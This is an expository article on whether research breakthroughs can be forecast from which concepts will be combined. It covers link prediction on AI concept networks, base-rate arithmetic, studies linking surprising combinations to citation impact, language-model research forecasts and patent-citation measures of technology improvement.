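Some researchers have trained models on past papers or patents to predict which ideas people will combine next. The models are good at telling likely pairs from unlikely ones but much worse at finding the few that will matter. There are billions of possible pairs, and the papers with the most impact often combine ideas in ways the models rate as improbable. Patent data also suggest that a technology's past trend already reflects its usual borrowing from other fields, but not the effect of a sudden advance in one of them.

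### A network of AI concepts

Science4Cast was a 2021 competition to predict which concepts AI researchers would study together next. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, describe how they built and tested it. (A later version appeared in a journal as *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence with machine learning-based link prediction* (2023).)

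1. They took the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers on AI and machine learning from 1992 to 2020. A program picked out key phrases, and after cleaning up the list they had 64,719 concepts.
2. They linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the same title or abstract, and dated each link. The finished network had 17.9 million linked pairs.
3. They cut the network off one, three or five years before 2021 and listed 10 million pairs that had no link yet. Each model had to rank these pairs by how likely they were to have a link by 2021.
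4. They compared the rankings with the links that formed.

The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random pair that later formed a link above a random pair that did not. Guessing scores 50%. The best models scored up to 93%. When the task was to predict which pairs would appear together in at least three papers, the best score was over 99%.

The most accurate methods gave a machine learning model statistics that people had chosen, such as how many links each concept had, how many neighbours two concepts shared, and how these numbers had changed. One method involved no training and scored each pair by adding up the two concepts' links, which gave pairs of popular concepts the highest scores. It beat some of the trained models, so popularity seems to explain a lot of the accuracy.

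The ten concepts with the most links include generic phrases such as "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale", and a new link to one of these is of no use to a forecaster. "Neural network" became the concept with the most links in 2005, and again in 2015. The adding rule would have ranked its pairing with almost any field that had not yet tried it near the top of the list, and Go would have been one of a great many such fields. Even a correct prediction that researchers would apply neural networks to Go would not have shown how strong the program would be. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't predict how important a link will be, and that a predictable link may not be surprising.

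### Two billion pairs

Suppose 1 in 10,000 pairs of concepts will lead to a notable advance. A network of 64,000 concepts has about 2.05 billion pairs, so about 205,000 of them would lead to one. Suppose also that a model correctly flags 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

- Correct flags: 0.8 × 205,000 = 164,000
- False alarms: 0.1 × 2.05 billion = 205 million

Only about one in 1,250 flagged pairs (0.08%) is correct. A model like this can still have an AUC of 93%, because the rarity of correct pairs greatly lowers the share of flags that are correct but doesn't affect the AUC. In the Science4Cast test, between 1% and 3% of the listed pairs went on to form links. At a rate of 2%, the same model would be correct on 14% of the pairs it flagged.

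The forecaster can do much better by looking only at the pairs with the highest scores. The table assumes that the scores of good pairs and bad pairs each follow a bell curve of the same width, with the curves set so that the first row matches the example above.

| Pairs flagged | Correct | Share of flags that are correct | Share of good pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million | 164,000 | 0.08% | 80% |
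| 2.1 million | 34,000 | 1.6% | 17% |
| 24,000 | 3,300 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 420 | 215 | 51% | 0.1% |

A stricter cut-off removes false alarms much faster than it removes correct flags. Between the first two rows, false alarms fall a hundredfold and correct flags only about fivefold. The last row is the least certain because real scores seldom follow a bell curve that far from the mean.

A short list like this would suit a scientist looking for a project, but it would be much less useful for forecasting whether any combination will produce a jump, because it leaves out 99.9% of the pairs that matter.

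### How well ranking works in practice

Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PreScience*, tried a similar task on 98,000 recent AI papers. For each new paper, a model had to rank several hundred thousand earlier papers by how often later work would draw on both. The best method, which an AI agent developed over 12 hours of trial and error, had an R-precision of 19%, meaning that if ten earlier papers qualified, about two would be in the model's top ten. Ranking papers by their similarity to the new paper's references scored 16%. Both methods did far better than chance, but about four in five of their top suggestions were wrong.

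Ranking can help even when the model is weak, as long as good answers are common. Gu and Krenn (2026), in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, built a network of 123,128 concepts from 58 million papers and had GPT-4 write personalised project ideas, many of them based on pairs of concepts. 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, rated 4,451 ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). About 25% of the ideas got a 4 or 5. A small neural network, given only statistics about the concepts and not the ideas themselves, predicted these ratings with an AUC of only 63%. Yet on average, 49% of its five top-ranked ideas got a 4 or 5, about twice the overall rate.

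The group leaders did not give higher ratings to ideas based on concept pairs that were predicted to be highly cited. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) reports an AUC of about 95% for predicting which new pairs of concepts would be highly cited. Gu and Krenn used this method to choose some of their pairs, and the group leaders gave the resulting ideas an average rating of 2.35, compared with 2.45 for ideas based on random pairs. An interesting idea may still fail, and Gu and Krenn didn't follow any of the ideas to see whether they worked.

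### The impact of surprising papers

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, modelled which combinations to expect so that they could identify unexpected ones. They used 19.9 million biomedical papers, about 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. Their model handles all of a paper's keywords together instead of in pairs, and does the same for the journals the paper cites.

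The expected frequency of a combination is its closeness multiplied by the popularity of its parts. To measure closeness, the model divides each keyword among a number of hidden topics. For two keywords *A* and *B*, it is

closeness = sum over topics of (*A*'s share in the topic × *B*'s share in the topic)

Suppose there are two topics, and keyword *A* is split 90/10 between them, *B* 80/20, and *C* 10/90. The closeness of *A* and *B* is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while the closeness of *A* and *C* is 0.18. If the keywords are equally popular, the model predicts about four papers that combine *A* and *B* for every one that combines *A* and *C*.

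After training on earlier years, the model correctly distinguished real sets of keywords from random ones at least 95% of the time in all three collections. Shi and Evans then called a paper surprising if the model had given its combination a low probability, and a hit if it was among the 10% most cited papers from its year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising journals were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers most surprising in both ways were hits. The most surprising patents were only twice as likely as random ones to be hits.

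These results broadly agree with the finding by Uzzi and colleagues that some atypical pairs of references make a hit more likely. But the link between surprise and impact depends partly on who judges the impact. Papers that won Nobel Prizes had surprising keywords but less surprising journals than the average paper. Shi and Evans suggest that this is because a single discipline awards each prize and undervalues work that crosses its boundaries, whereas scientists from all fields can cite a paper.

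### Whether the important combinations are the least predictable

If half of the least expected papers become hits, a forecaster who checks combinations from most to least likely will reach many of the hits last. This is a problem for the methods above, but it doesn't mean the forecaster should bet on improbable combinations.

The main reason is that Shi and Evans studied only published work. Suppose a familiar pair has a 10% chance of leading to a published paper, which has a 10% chance of being a hit, while an unfamiliar pair has a 0.1% chance of leading to a paper, which has a 50% chance of being a hit. The chance of a hit is then 1% for the familiar pair and 0.05% for the unfamiliar one. The familiar pair is 20 times as likely to produce a hit, even though a published paper on the unfamiliar pair is five times as likely to be one. However, there are so many unfamiliar pairs that together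 they could still produce a large share of the hits, and nobody could name those hits in advance.

Gu and Krenn found that their model predicted more citations for pairs of heavily cited concepts, whereas Shi and Evans found more citations for surprising combinations. These findings may seem to disagree because the two studies start with different combinations. Gu and Krenn's model starts with pairs that nobody has joined, so part of its task is to predict whether anyone will join them, while Shi and Evans start with combinations that people have already published.

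Shi and Evans also expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on peer review, because reviewers are sceptical of unusual work and reject much of it. The most surprising papers may not account for most hits. If they were 1% of all papers and half of them were hits, they would account for only 5% of the hits.

Specialists may also find a combination fairly obvious even when the keywords and journals make it look improbable. Several groups, for example, were already adding neural networks to Go programs when AlphaGo appeared.

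### Language models

Language models can help with the first step, turning papers into concepts. *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they extract concepts more efficiently than automatic keyword methods, and that adding information about what the concepts mean improves predictions of new links between them. Models have more trouble identifying which ideas a paper combines. In *CHIMERA* (2025), which collects such combinations from abstracts, models did this less well than people.

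Others have asked language models for forecasts without building a network first. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the recent machine learning papers on a topic and asked for five research ideas. Another model then judged whether papers from roughly the next three months had carried out any of them. The team did this for 52 topics on 12 dates, or 624 times in all. These are the results when the models worked from a one-paragraph summary of recent papers:

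| Model | At least one of the five ideas matched a paper | Share of ideas that matched | Breadth of ideas (0 to 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 76% | 30% | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 95% | 53% | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (Alibaba) | 95% | 55% | 6.5 |

The Qwen models' lead may come partly from the breadth of their ideas, which were much broader than GPT-4.1's (last column). Each topic had about 300 later papers on average that a vague idea might match. Across most of the models and methods tested, the broadest ideas matched a later paper 41% of the time and the most specific ones 21%. The team could not separate the effect of breadth from that of better forecasting. People also find it hard to judge whether a paper carries out an idea. In an earlier part of the project, eight people's judgements agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

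A model's training data may also include the papers it is supposed to predict. *HindSight* (2026) compares a model's ideas with papers from the 30 months after June 2023, but the model's training data run to December 2023, so it could be reproducing papers from the first six months. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) reduces this problem by training models on 2024 conference papers and testing them on 2025 ones, although researchers often post papers online months before a conference.

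Ajith and colleagues gave models the earlier work that had most influenced a real paper and asked them to write that paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 graded every result, including its own, from 1 to 10 for similarity to the original. Its own results averaged 5.6, and those of a GPT-5 agent that could also search the earlier literature averaged 5.9. Submitting one of the influential papers as the answer would have scored 4.3, so even when given the relevant earlier work, the models predicted the new paper only somewhat better than this baseline.

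The team also had models generate a year of AI research, one day at a time, adding each invented paper to the literature that later ones could draw on. The invented papers were less varied than the real papers from that year and became increasingly similar to earlier invented ones. A forecaster who used such a simulation to look for unusual combinations would probably find too few.

### Gains that trend lines already include

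Patent researchers have made more progress on an easier problem. They use a technology's position in the network of patent citations to predict how fast the technology as a whole will improve, rather than which particular combinations will occur.

The key measure is centrality, which *Pre-existing technological core and roots for the CRISPR breakthrough* describes as the number of citation paths between other patents that pass through a given patent. If a patent cites three earlier patents and four later ones cite it, 3 × 4 = 12 short paths run through it. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found that centrality accounted for 64% of the variation in yearly improvement rates across 30 technologies. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*,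 published centrality measurements for 5.26 million US patents. According to MIT News, a team including Magee, Triulzi and Singh later used the method to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 technologies.

One explanation is that technologies improve faster when they exchange more knowledge with others. In that case, part of their past improvement came from other fields, and a trend line through their past performance already includes that contribution. The causation could also run partly the other way, since inventors may cite a technology more because it is improving quickly.

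A trend line is reliable only while fields keep borrowing from each other at the usual pace. *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020) uses US patents from 1836 to 2017 to forecast how much patenting will occur in each technology. Forecasts that also used the records of linked technologies were substantially more accurate than those based only on each technology's own record. This is probably the most direct evidence that forecasting field by field leaves out useful information.

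Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023) studied 6.5 million patents in *A new mapping of technological interdependence* and found that a sector responds fairly quickly when neighbouring sectors become more innovative. The effect of closer links between sectors takes longer to appear but lasts longer.

Suppose a technology improves by 20% a year and 5 of those percentage points come from a neighbouring field. If the neighbour's contribution doubles, the rate rises to 25%. After one year, the old trend line is only 4% too low, which is easy to mistake for noise. After five years, it is 18% too low, predicting a 2.5-fold improvement when the true figure is 3.1-fold. Someone watching the neighbouring field could have raised the forecast at the start. The two studies measured patenting, not performance, so they don't show how large this effect would be for an AI benchmark.

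In AI research, Ajith and colleagues predicted how the share of papers on each of 4,334 pairs of topics would change from one year to the next. Extending the past trend worked better than the four other simple methods they tried, but it explained only 19% of the variation. It explained 15% for single topics, so pairs were no harder to extrapolate. But for a pair with no papers so far, extending the trend predicts that there will never be any.
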